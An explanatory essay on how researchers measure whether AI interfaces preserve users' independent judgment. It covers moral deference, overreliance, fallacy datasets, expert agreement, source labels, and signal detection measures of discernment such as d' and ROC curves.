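# Measuring whether AI interfaces preserve users' independent judgment

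## What does it mean to keep one's own judgment while using AI?

Independent judgment means reaching or revising a conclusion by assessing the reasons oneself, with or without help. Chatbots now supply fluent reasons on almost any subject within seconds, and many AI interfaces have features meant to keep users thinking for themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to test whether these features work. They take much of their vocabulary from philosophers, who have long argued about when to take another person's word.

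Suppose a user named Nadia asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Beforehand, she would have rated her agreement with "eating meat is wrong" at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot replies with four well-written paragraphs arguing that farm animals feel pain, that farming causes a great deal of it, that most people in rich countries could eat well without meat, and that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the pain. After reading them, Nadia rates her agreement at 70.

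The new rating does not show how she reached it. She may have stopped at the last step of the argument, tested it on other pleasures that cause animals pain, and found that she accepted it. Or she may have skimmed, noticed that the text sounded like someone who had thought harder than she had, and gone along with it. Learning that eating meat is wrong would not settle which happened, because people can go along with a true conclusion as easily as a false one. If she had stayed at 30, we would not know why either. She might have found a flaw in the argument, or she might distrust everything a chatbot writes.

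### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises, and any other argument is unsound. "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" is sound. "All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land" is valid because the conclusion would be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because the first premise is false.

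The argument "some mammals can fly; bats are mammals; so bats can fly" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true. Replacing "bats" with "whales" makes the flaw obvious. Readers who already know that bats fly will tend to accept the original, and they can likewise accept an invalid argument for a moral conclusion they like.

Nadia's four paragraphs argue that causing animals pain without need is wrong, that eating meat causes animals pain without need, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. The argument is valid. Whether it is sound depends on premises that people dispute, including what counts as a need. If the second premise covered only meat from factory farms and the conclusion stayed the same, the argument would be invalid, though a reader could easily miss the change in four paragraphs of good prose. Much sensible everyday reasoning also fails the strict standard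 of validity, because it makes its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

### Deference

Nadia defers when she goes along with the AI because its text sounds expert. Deference is adopting a conclusion because the AI asserts it, rather than because of the reasons for it. The philosopher Robert Howell uses a similar definition for deference between people in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012). He looks at what sustains a belief rather than what first prompted it. If advice leads someone to see a reason, and that reason alone then sustains the belief, he does not count it as deference.

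One way to test this is to tell Nadia the next day that the chatbot argues for whichever side a coin toss selects. If she deferred to it, she no longer has a reason for her 70. If the argument convinced her, she may want to recheck its facts about farming, but she can keep her view that taste does not justify pain. Mixed cases are probably common. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), who ran experiments on how people take such advice for *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, note that someone may change her mind partly because a friend's reasons are good and partly because she trusts the friend.

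It is sensible to defer to others on most facts. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. Hardly anyone checks this or needs to, as long as there is no good reason to doubt the physicist. Howell sees nothing wrong with using Google Maps to find his way around New York, but relying on an imagined app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions just as reliably, still seems worse to him. He argues that the risk of manipulation doesn't explain this unease, because the unease remains when people defer to their own past views. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should believe that it is. But if he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view for that reason alone.

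In *Moral Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who accepts a moral claim only on another person's word may lack understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same for similar cases that differ in detail. Bare testimony ("it is wrong to eat animals") rarely passes on these abilities, which take practice. Hills also ties them to the moral worth of actions. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. A researcher could test for these abilities by asking someone who believes that eating animals is wrong about leather or fishing, and seeing whether they can apply the argument to those cases.

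Howell doubts that understanding is all that matters, and he uses invented characters to argue the point. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his starting points from Google Morals and explains everything else flawlessly. Sam has written one dissertation for utilitarianism and another against it, and lets the app decide between them. Both reach the right answer and can explain it as well as anyone. Alastair is equally well trained and reasons from his own intuitions, but he makes a subtle mistake. His conclusion is false, so he cannot understand why it is true, but he has judged for himself in a way that Urkel and Sam have not. Ursula reliably does the right thing but is bad at saying why. Urkel will therefore score higher than Alastair on a test of correct answers, and Ursula will fail if the test scores explanations.

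Howell proposes that a belief held by deference is cut off from the believer's character. Someone who learns from an app that she should give to the needy may feel no motivation to do it, and the belief may not connect with anything else she thinks. Hills replies that these connections can form later, and that a view someone "just sees" to be right may be equally isolated.

Howell also thinks that some kinds of moral deference are worse than others. Taking an expert's word on whether animals suffer seems harmless, even when a moral verdict depends on it. Asking a priest to weigh values one already holds is somewhat troubling, and adopting a new basic value because somebody said so is the most troubling. By this measure, Nadia could accept the chatbot's facts about farming on trust and still judge the moral question for herself.

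### Does it matter how one gets to the right answer?

A rival view holds that being right matters more than how one got there. Landes and colleagues find it among writers on artificial moral advisers who put the reliability of moral decisions first and conclude that people should defer to a morally superior agent. If eating meat is wrong, animals benefit when Nadia abstains, however she reached her decision. Hills describes Karen Jones's case of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should accept what the women around him tell him even when he cannot see their reasons. Paulina Sliwa, whom Hills also discusses, goes further and argues that moral deference looks bad mainly because the standard examples involve people ignorant of basic morality, questions so controversial that no reliable adviser is available, or a wish to escape responsibility.

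Even critics of deference accept that it is sometimes the better choice. Howell accepts that a person who could learn a moral truth only by deferring should usually defer, since they would otherwise risk doing wrong. Hills allows that some people do better when someone tells them what to do. The remaining dispute is whether anything of value is lost when deference goes well.

The two sides disagree less about actual chatbots than this suggests, because nobody has shown that any chatbot is as reliable as Google Morals. Checking an adviser's moral track record seems to require already knowing the right answers. Howell thinks one can check the adviser on familiar questions and then trust it on less familiar ones, but that also takes judgment. So even someone who cares only about outcomes needs users to notice bad advice. The two views still disagree about a user who follows a highly reliable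 AI without ever looking at its reasons, which is fine on the outcome view.

### Reliance and safeguards

Computer scientists usually study this through behavior. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and argue that reliance must be kept separate from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Raees and Papangelis also argue that high agreement with an accurate system is poor evidence of good judgment, because a user who accepts everything the system says will show high agreement too.

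Overreliance differs from deference. A user who defers to a correct answer is not overrelying, while one who carefully weighs a subtly bad argument and accepts it is overrelying without deferring. Overreliance also has a clear meaning only when someone knows that the AI is wrong, which makes the concept hard to apply to moral questions.

A safeguard is a feature of an AI interface meant to protect the user's own judgment. For example, the interface can show a warning under each answer that the answer may be mistaken, respond to a moral question with questions instead of a verdict, set out the best case for each side, or ask the user to type in her own view before it displays anything. These safeguards all sound sensible, but that is weak evidence that they work. Raees and Papangelis sorted the interventions in their studies by effect on appropriate reliance, meaning the ability to tell correct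 advice from incorrect and act accordingly. They counted positive effects in seven studies, negative in five and no explicit effect in six.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, an announcement of October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its public description of how it wants its models to behave around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a more detailed passage, under which the model may help a user reflect before she sends an angry email but should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give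 little guidance for hard cases. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models has a section on "preserving epistemic autonomy", which covers manipulation and complacent dependence. Anthropic considers some dependence healthy, such as relying on doctors and encyclopedias one cannot check, as long as people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. Only evidence about users can show whether their trust does respond this way.

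### What researchers can measure

Nobody can observe independent judgment directly. Researchers can observe several outcomes that bear on it:

- Discernment is the ability to accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones, apart from any general trust or suspicion. Signal detection theory supplies the mathematics for separating the two.
- Belief change is the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after contact with the AI. Nadia's is 40 points. The figure becomes informative when researchers compare it across good and bad arguments for the same claim.
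- Resistance to misleading shows up in a stress test, a trial in which the AI is deliberately made to argue for something false or to argue badly.
- Retained skill requires an unaided test: new items, without the AI, after a period of using it.
- Independence across users concerns groups. If a million people put Nadia's question to one model and all get the same four paragraphs, each may weigh them carefully and the million may still share one blind spot.

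A safeguard can improve one aspect of independent judgment while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. For example, a stern warning might help users resist a misleading AI simply by making them less likely to believe anything.

### How an experiment works

Suppose a team wants to know whether displaying both sides helps people in Nadia's position. It asks 800 people to rate the claim, read the chatbot's text and rate the claim again. This before-and-after rating can't show by itself what caused a change, because some people's answers shift when they are asked the same question twice, and others guess what the researchers hope to see. So the team also needs a control group that follows the same procedure without being shown both sides.

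How participants are assigned to groups also matters. If they could choose, the more careful ones might pick the two-sided display, and their carefulness would look like an effect of the display. Random assignment is in effect a coin toss for each person, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, and with hundreds of people they tend to be small.

In an invented example, agreement rises by 20 points in the control group and by 10 with the display. Whether that is good depends on the argument. If it was sound, the display may have kept people from a conclusion they had reason to accept. The team can also randomly assign half of each group to read a sound version of the argument and half to read a flawed one. A display that halves the rise in agreement for both versions has made people harder to persuade, while one that reduces it only for the flawed version has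 helped them judge the argument.

The same approach can help us study deference. Landes and colleagues compared AI recommendations backed by good reasons, by absurd reasons and by none. If a recommendation without reasons influences people as much as one with good reasons, the reasons probably have little effect. This comparison measures group averages, so it cannot show which of the two Nadia did.

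With this many outcomes, one will sometimes look favorable by chance. To guard against picking that one afterwards, researchers can preregister a study by publicly recording, before they collect data, what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. Readers can then compare the plan with the published result. Plenty of good studies lack such a plan, and Landes and colleagues state that they did not preregister their first study, though they made its data and materials public. A surprising result from a study without a plan needs to be replicated more urgently than one that the researchers predicted in writing.

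## How can a test know which arguments are sound?

The experiment on Nadia's argument depended on the team having a sound version and a flawed version to hand out. Somebody has to write both and know which is sound before anyone can measure discernment. This is easy for a question about arithmetic, but it isn't obvious that anybody can do it for a question about eating meat.

### Questions with a known answer

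The simplest approach is to use arguments about facts that can be looked up. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) presents LoFa, a collection of 19,492 fallacious arguments on 1,952 questions from existing sets such as TruthfulQA. A language model checked each argument for the intended fallacy. In an earlier trial, the model had agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. An error rate of 5% would still leave almost a thousand arguments mislabelled.

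A known answer shows whether an argument's conclusion is true, but a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If the flawed arguments in a test always support false answers, a participant who knows the answers can get full marks without reading the reasoning. The test therefore also needs some flawed arguments for true conclusions.

A few philosophical questions also have checkable answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. The questions cover situations such as having your own behavior accurately predicted. One expert wrote most of the questions, and another validated all of them. A further 130 questions ask about attitudes rather than ability and do not count towards the score.

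Cooper and colleagues also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, nobody should think "fish and crabs feel pain" is more probable than "fish feel pain", whether or not fish do feel pain. Researchers could test people the same way. They wouldn't need to know the right answers, but a person could pass the test and still be wrong about everything.

### Arguments that are invalid by construction

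A test can label arguments by whether they are logically valid, which doesn't depend on facts about the world. For example, the argument "if animals have rights, factory farming is wrong; factory farming is wrong; so animals have rights" is invalid whatever one thinks about animals, because factory farming could be wrong for some other reason, such as the harm it does to workers. A researcher can write arguments with the same faulty form on hundreds of different subjects, and the labels will be correct even when the subjects are morally controversial, though participants' own opinions can still sway their answers.

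But the labels are correct only under the strict standard. A charitable reader may take the argument to mean that rights best explain why factory farming is wrong, which is a reasonable but inconclusive way to argue. The instructions must therefore specify that readers are judging whether the conclusion has to follow. Even then, the test covers only validity, and such bare arguments are very different from the four paragraphs Nadia read.

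### Collections of labelled fallacies

Collections of everyday fallacies come closer to what people read. For *CoCoLoFa*, one of the largest, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) had 143 crowd workers write 7,706 comments on news articles, with suggestions from GPT-4. For each comment, the worker was instructed either to use a particular fallacy, such as a slippery slope, or to avoid fallacies, so the label records what the writer was trying to do.

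Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 of the comments. Their agreement averaged 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the label "no fallacy" it was only 0.28. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, rather than which one. For example, one commenter argued that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. One expert called this a fallacy, while the other thought it was a fair use of the word "democracy".

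Discussion resolves only some of the disagreements between annotators. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two expert annotators labelled and discussed passages over repeated rounds. They corrected their slips but still disagreed where a passage allowed more than one reading. *MAFALDA* (2023) accepts several correct labels for the same passage. That seems a reasonable way to describe the texts, but it is a problem for a test of discernment when the correct labels include both a fallacy and "no fallacy".

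A worse problem is that the supposedly good arguments in a test may not be comparable to the fallacies. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) starts from the idea that most fallacies are failed uses of a respectable pattern of argument. For example, an appeal to expertise is reasonable when it cites a climatologist on the climate but fails when it cites a talk-show host. A fair test therefore needs both good and bad uses of the same pattern. Yet when two annotators reviewed 183 "no fallacy" items from four collections, they found only three good arguments that used the same pattern as one of the fallacies. The rest were mostly bare opinions, fragments, or unrelated kinds of argument.

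A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of that collection's own "no fallacy" comments as fallacies. It wrongly flagged 58.9% of the good arguments they wrote to match the fallacies in pattern, topic, length and style. They didn't test people this way, but a participant who objects whenever anyone cites an expert would also look discerning on most of these collections.

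### A pair with one planted flaw

The remedy is to write arguments in pairs, so that the good one has everything the bad one has except the flaw. Here is an invented argument with a flaw in it:

> Adults have a right to spend their own money as they like. What people have a right to do cannot be wrong. A man who buys a second yacht is spending his own money as he likes. So buying the yacht cannot be wrong.

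The argument reads smoothly, and each premise sounds plausible by itself, but it uses "a right to" in two senses. In the first sentence, the phrase means that nobody may stop the man. In the second, it has to mean that the act is morally acceptable. People often have a right, in the first sense, to do something wrong. For example, nobody may force them to visit a dying parent, but refusing to go may still be wrong. An argument that uses a phrase in two senses like this equivocates. If each premise has the meaning that makes it plausible, the conclusion doesn't follow.

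A repaired version keeps the conclusion, the tone and even the number of words:

> Adults wrong nobody when they spend their own money as they like. An act that wrongs nobody cannot be wrong. A man who buys a second yacht is spending his own money as he likes. So buying the yacht cannot be wrong.

The repair has removed the equivocation, so the conclusion now follows. The first two premises use "wronging somebody" in the same sense, and the second explicitly links wronging somebody to doing wrong. But no test designer can settle whether the argument is sound, because people disagree morally about its premises. Anyone who thinks that the rich owe help to the starving will reject the first, and the second will be rejected by anyone who thinks it wrong to destroy the last tree of a species even if nobody is worse off.

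So it would be unfair to mark people down for rejecting the conclusion of the repaired argument, or for accepting it. A test can fairly have them judge whether the conclusion follows and identify which premise someone would have to deny to reject it. They can also explain what went wrong in the flawed version, but marking those answers takes some care. One participant may write that "right" changes its meaning. Another may hold the first meaning fixed and write that the second premise is then false. Both have found the flaw, but marking them only on whether they called the argument valid or invalid would count one of them wrong, because the first calls it invalid and the second calls it valid with a false premise.

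*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the strength of an objection depends on which premise it targets. The example is a valid argument that is supposed to derive a moral claim from purely factual ones: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critics reject the derivation. One objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. The other objects that the second premise contains one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three expert raters scored the first objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 and the second between 0.95 and 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9. *Can language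 models reconstruct a moral argument?* likewise describes a test that scores the reconstruction of premises instead of the moral verdict.

The yacht pair shares most of its wording. Singh and colleagues avoid this in their own pairs because, if someone flags the repaired version of an argument, phrases left over from the flawed one may be the reason. They write each good argument from scratch, and also write one on the same topic that uses a different pattern, to see which feature triggers the flag. In tests of people, small edits have the advantage that little besides the flaw can explain a difference in responses to the two versions, provided that nobody sees both. But a participant may have learned to distrust the phrase "a right to". To catch this, the test could include an argument that uses the phrase properly: people have a right to spend their money as they like, nobody may stop them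 doing what they have a right to do, so nobody may stop the man buying his yacht.

Such pairs need careful checking. Singh and colleagues had one language model write good counterparts to CoCoLoFa's fallacies and another judge the results. The judge discarded 128 of 783, and in 124 of those the argument had departed from the intended pattern.

### The same flaw in other words

Matching arguments for tone matters because tone has measurable effects. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models write four emotional versions of each of 200 short fallacious arguments. Some versions added an anecdote or a vivid image, and others used loaded words, changing "don't like" K-pop to "hate" it, for example. Three crowd workers labelled each argument with one of five fallacies or none.

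The researchers scored the majority labels with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each type of fallacy is found with few false positives. The original arguments scored 0.563, while the rewrites scored between 0.380 and 0.533, depending on the model and the technique, an average drop of about 14.5%. Rewrites that added more text tended to lower the score less, perhaps because the original argument stayed intact beside the new sentence, which is another reason to match length.

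The study has two weaknesses as evidence about discernment. First, some rewrites in the main study may have changed the argument along with its tone. In a preliminary check, annotators found the faulty reasoning intact in only 89% of rewrites, and the problem may have persisted even though the team then dropped the technique that most often altered the reasoning. Second, the set contained no good arguments, so somebody who called every argument fallacious would have scored 100%. The share of arguments that people called fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%, which could mean either that they noticed fewer fallacies or that they had become more lenient towards all arguments.

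Source labels matter even when the wording is the same. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 comments each from CoCoLoFa, half of them fallacious. Participants were randomly told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or were told nothing about the source. They rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

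| Stated source | Mean rating of fallacious comments |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without fallacies got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. So the gap between good and bad comments was nearly one and a half points when people saw no label, but only about half a point when they believed a human had led the writing. Since "AI" and no label gave similar results, the human label seems to have made people lenient, rather than the AI label making them strict. People who saw either of the two human-led labels also spent about three minutes less on the task. The answer key comes from CoCoLoFa, on which the experts often disagreed.

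A safeguard could easily change an argument's wording or apparent source by accident. For example, a two-sided display might also make the chatbot's prose calmer or put a human editor's name on it. If users then spot more flaws, the second side may not be the reason. The experimenters should write the arguments in advance and show every group the same words under the same label, unless they want to study wording or source.

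A test should also avoid taking its good arguments from one kind of author and its bad ones from another. Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques written by AI models in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A rater could do well by recognising the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* checked for this by rewriting critiques, and found that its trained AI judge kept its improvement on the new versions. A test for people could also rewrite its arguments.

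### When experts disagree

For most philosophical arguments, the only available answer key is the opinion of people who know the subject. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) gives fairly discouraging evidence about how well such people agree. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 AI-written counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts. They all accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun", but they split over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child of doing something wrong. Kappa between pairs of raters ran from 0.10 to 0.38, better than chance but too low for any single rater to serve as the key. Replacing the humans with a model would change the key considerably, since Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the counterexamples and the humans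 accepted 32% on average.

Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic. Their approach, which rates arguments rather than conclusions, is probably the best one available for contested questions. Nobody knows for certain whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and critics can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to a version that covers only finite cases. Raters score several features of each critique separately, including how central the point it attacks is, how strongly it attacks that point, and how clear it is.

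In a trial, four to six raters scored up to 52 critiques independently and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. The discussions reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an intuition was. Most of the initial disagreement came from different readings of the texts and different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs.

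These raters knew one another's work and talked at length, so a panel of strangers might agree less. Cooper and colleagues note that other raters could have produced different results. In their later, larger dataset of 1,461 rated arguments, they estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. Anyone who uses such ratings to test people needs a similar estimate. Without one, a participant who judges as well as the experts will appear to be making mistakes.

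A test that includes only arguments on which all the experts agree has a clearer answer key, but it leaves out the cases where users most need their own judgment. A better compromise may be to score answers as right or wrong when the experts are unanimous and, when they disagree, to ask participants for the strongest objection and have several experts rate the answers.

### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

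In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave a reason to hesitate before hiding a text's author, even though the labelling experiment makes that look like good practice. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but argues that readers don't have time to check every detail, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. He counts expert authorship as evidence that a text deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced exactly the same text. He reasons that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of, which a model's draft doesn't gain when an expert merely agrees with it.

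Some replies accept the principle but dispute how far it goes. Dale Miller thinks that once a good journal has published a paper, it matters much less whether a human wrote it. The commenter Grumpy Logician answers that papers vary a lot even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought hardest about the topic. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about word choice but sees no public way to verify human authorship, so a rule requiring it would depend on pledges and editors' hunches. Leiter Reports (2026) includes a stronger view than Schwitzgebel's, that philosophy resembles literature and the origin of ideas is crucial.

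Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if it came from an AI. He later pointed to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem that mathematician Levent Alpöge had disproved by using Claude to find an explicit counterexample. Mathematicians began checking the counterexample, which they could do regardless of who or what had found it. Patrick Lin replied that philosophy usually has no such check. Braham answered that parts of it do, for example when someone shows that two principles are equivalent or that a position reduces to the one it was meant to avoid.

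Both seem right about different cases, and the yacht argument contains one of each. A reader can find the shift in "right" without knowing who wrote the argument, so the author's reputation should not matter on that point. If a premise instead reported what economists have found about charity, most readers could not check it on the spot, and it would make sense to care whether it came from an economist or a careless chatbot. Knowing the source also affects how hard people try. One commenter on Daily Nous used to assume that a difficult passage would be worth working through, but no longer assumes this when an AI wrote it.

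A test that hides the source therefore measures how well people judge the text itself. It cannot show whether they give a source the weight it deserves, which is part of judging well outside the laboratory. The labelling experiment also did not show that people should ignore authorship in general, because, as Nahar and colleagues note, its labels carried no useful information, and real labels sometimes do.

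Hiding the source may not work anyway. Cooper and colleagues hid it from their raters and report that AI authorship was "often obvious". Merely suspecting AI authorship can distort a verdict, and Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees to pause their work for this reason. Researchers can at least ask participants afterwards who they think wrote each argument, and check whether the guesses correlate with the ratings.

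## Do users tell sound arguments from unsound ones, or only grow more suspicious?

With a set of arguments labelled sound and unsound, researchers can count how often users accept each kind. Suppose users of a chatbot accept 80% of the sound arguments and 60% of the unsound ones. After the company adds a stern warning to every answer, they accept only 60% of the sound arguments and 37% of the unsound ones. Since users now reject more arguments of both kinds, they may have become harder to persuade without becoming better judges.

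Signal detection theory offers a way to measure users' ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones separately from their general suspicion. It grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who is quick to report planes but not good at recognizing them may report one at every flicker on the screen. That operator will never miss a plane, but will also send fighters after flocks of birds.

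### Hits, false alarms and d'

The hit rate H is the share of sound arguments that users accept, and the false alarm rate F is the share of unsound arguments that they accept. Where people dispute a moral argument's premises, researchers can classify arguments as "valid" or "invalid" instead and calculate both rates the same way.

The theory assumes that each argument gives the reader some impression of its strength. Sound arguments seem stronger on average, but some are clumsy and some unsound ones are slick, so a graph of the impressions would show two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of argument. The reader accepts every argument that seems stronger than some threshold.

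Discernment is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d', pronounced "d prime". If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the reader can't tell the two kinds apart at all. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for readers who accept arguments readily and positive for readers who reject them readily. Both follow from the two rates:

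d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Without a safeguard, the d' of the chatbot's users is z(80%) − z(60%) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59.

The table compares the stern warning, safeguard A, with an invented safeguard B, which asks users to name the weakest premise before they decide.

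| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Simple difference | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| A: stern warning | 60% | 37% | 23 points | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| B: weakest premise | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.10 | −0.29 |

Asking users for the weakest premise is the only intervention that improves discernment. The warning makes users stricter but leaves d' unchanged. Even so, the simple difference between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound arguments rises from 20 to 23 points with the warning, which would appear as a significant improvement in a large enough experiment.

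The difference rises because bell curves are tall in the middle and thin at the ends, so moving the threshold towards the middle changes the share of each curve above it by a different amount. A reader whose ability stays fixed at a d' of 0.59 can show a difference of up to 23 points with a threshold halfway between the curves, but only about 4 points if she accepts 95% of unsound arguments.

The value of c also rises when users have to name the weakest premise, though they accept as many sound arguments as before. If the unsound arguments now seem weaker to them, c rises because the midpoint between the curves shifts down while the threshold stays the same. So a change in c doesn't by itself prove that users have changed their standards.

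### Ratings and the ROC curve

Many experiments ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, then subtract the average rating of the bad items from that of the good ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that this difference depends heavily on how people use the scale. Higham used to mark essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%. After moving to Britain, he had to lower his marks to an average of about 62%. He still distinguished good essays from poor ones, but used different numbers to express those opinions.

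Higham and colleagues modelled people who rate true and false news from 1 to 7 and whose ability to tell them apart (d') is fixed at 1. If these people use the whole scale evenly, their average ratings for true and false news differ by 0.997. If they become stricter, the difference rises to 1.184. If they are unbiased but give mostly 1s and 7s, it rises to 2.180. An intervention that only encouraged people to give more extreme ratings could therefore look very successful without making them any better at telling true news from false.

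The remedy that Higham and colleagues recommend is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. It uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose people rate 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments from 1 to 4, with these invented results:

| Rating | Sound arguments | Unsound arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 40 |

If only a 4 counts as acceptance, the hit rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 10%. If a 3 also counts, the rates are 60% and 30%, and if a 2 counts too, they are 85% and 60%. The ROC curve plots these pairs, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. The curve is a straight diagonal for someone who can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and it bends towards the top left corner as that ability improves. A stricter reader produces points further down the same curve.

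The area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Here it is about 0.69, so a randomly chosen sound argument has about a 69% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one, counting ties as half. Across the three cases that Higham and colleagues modelled, the area varied by only 0.019.

### The dispute over misinformation training

Misinformation researchers have argued about this problem for several years. Some train people by "inoculation", exposing them to a weak dose of manipulation so that they can recognize it later. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news and winning followers with tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. People rate fake news as less reliable after playing, and researchers in early studies counted this as evidence that the game works.

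Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19. One of the papers had not reported its ratings of true news, and another had left them out of its main analysis. The largest dataset came from a study with no control group, in which 13,564 players rated three fake and two true items before and after the game. The area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, or 0.17 standard deviations, while response bias shifted towards strictness by 0.40 standard deviations.

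The games did less well in controlled studies. In one, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true news from fake, went from 0.73 to 0.75 for 96 players of *Bad News*. That change could easily be chance, but the players became clearly more inclined to call news false. In another study, the area rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for players of *Go Viral!*, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for people who hadn't played. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games mainly made people call more news false.

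*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation make people doubt true claims as well as false ones, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, a fact-check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in other false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and belief in true claims by 0.11 points. Most of the interventions reduced belief in true claims in the United States and Poland, but none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

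This study by Hoes and colleagues didn't test inoculation, though people sometimes cite it as independent confirmation of the criticism of inoculation. The psychologist Stafford says in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it applied the same analysis to new data, but it analyzed average ratings of three true and two false statements, which is the kind of measure Higham criticizes. By that measure, fact-checks improved discernment in the United States, but none of the other interventions did. The study is good evidence that interventions can reduce belief in true claims, but weak evidence about whether they improve or worsen discernment.

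Hoes and colleagues also point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small drop in belief in true news may outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false news. The same applies to the invented stern warning. If 10 of every 100 of the chatbot's arguments are unsound, the warning makes users reject 18 more sound arguments and about two more unsound ones.

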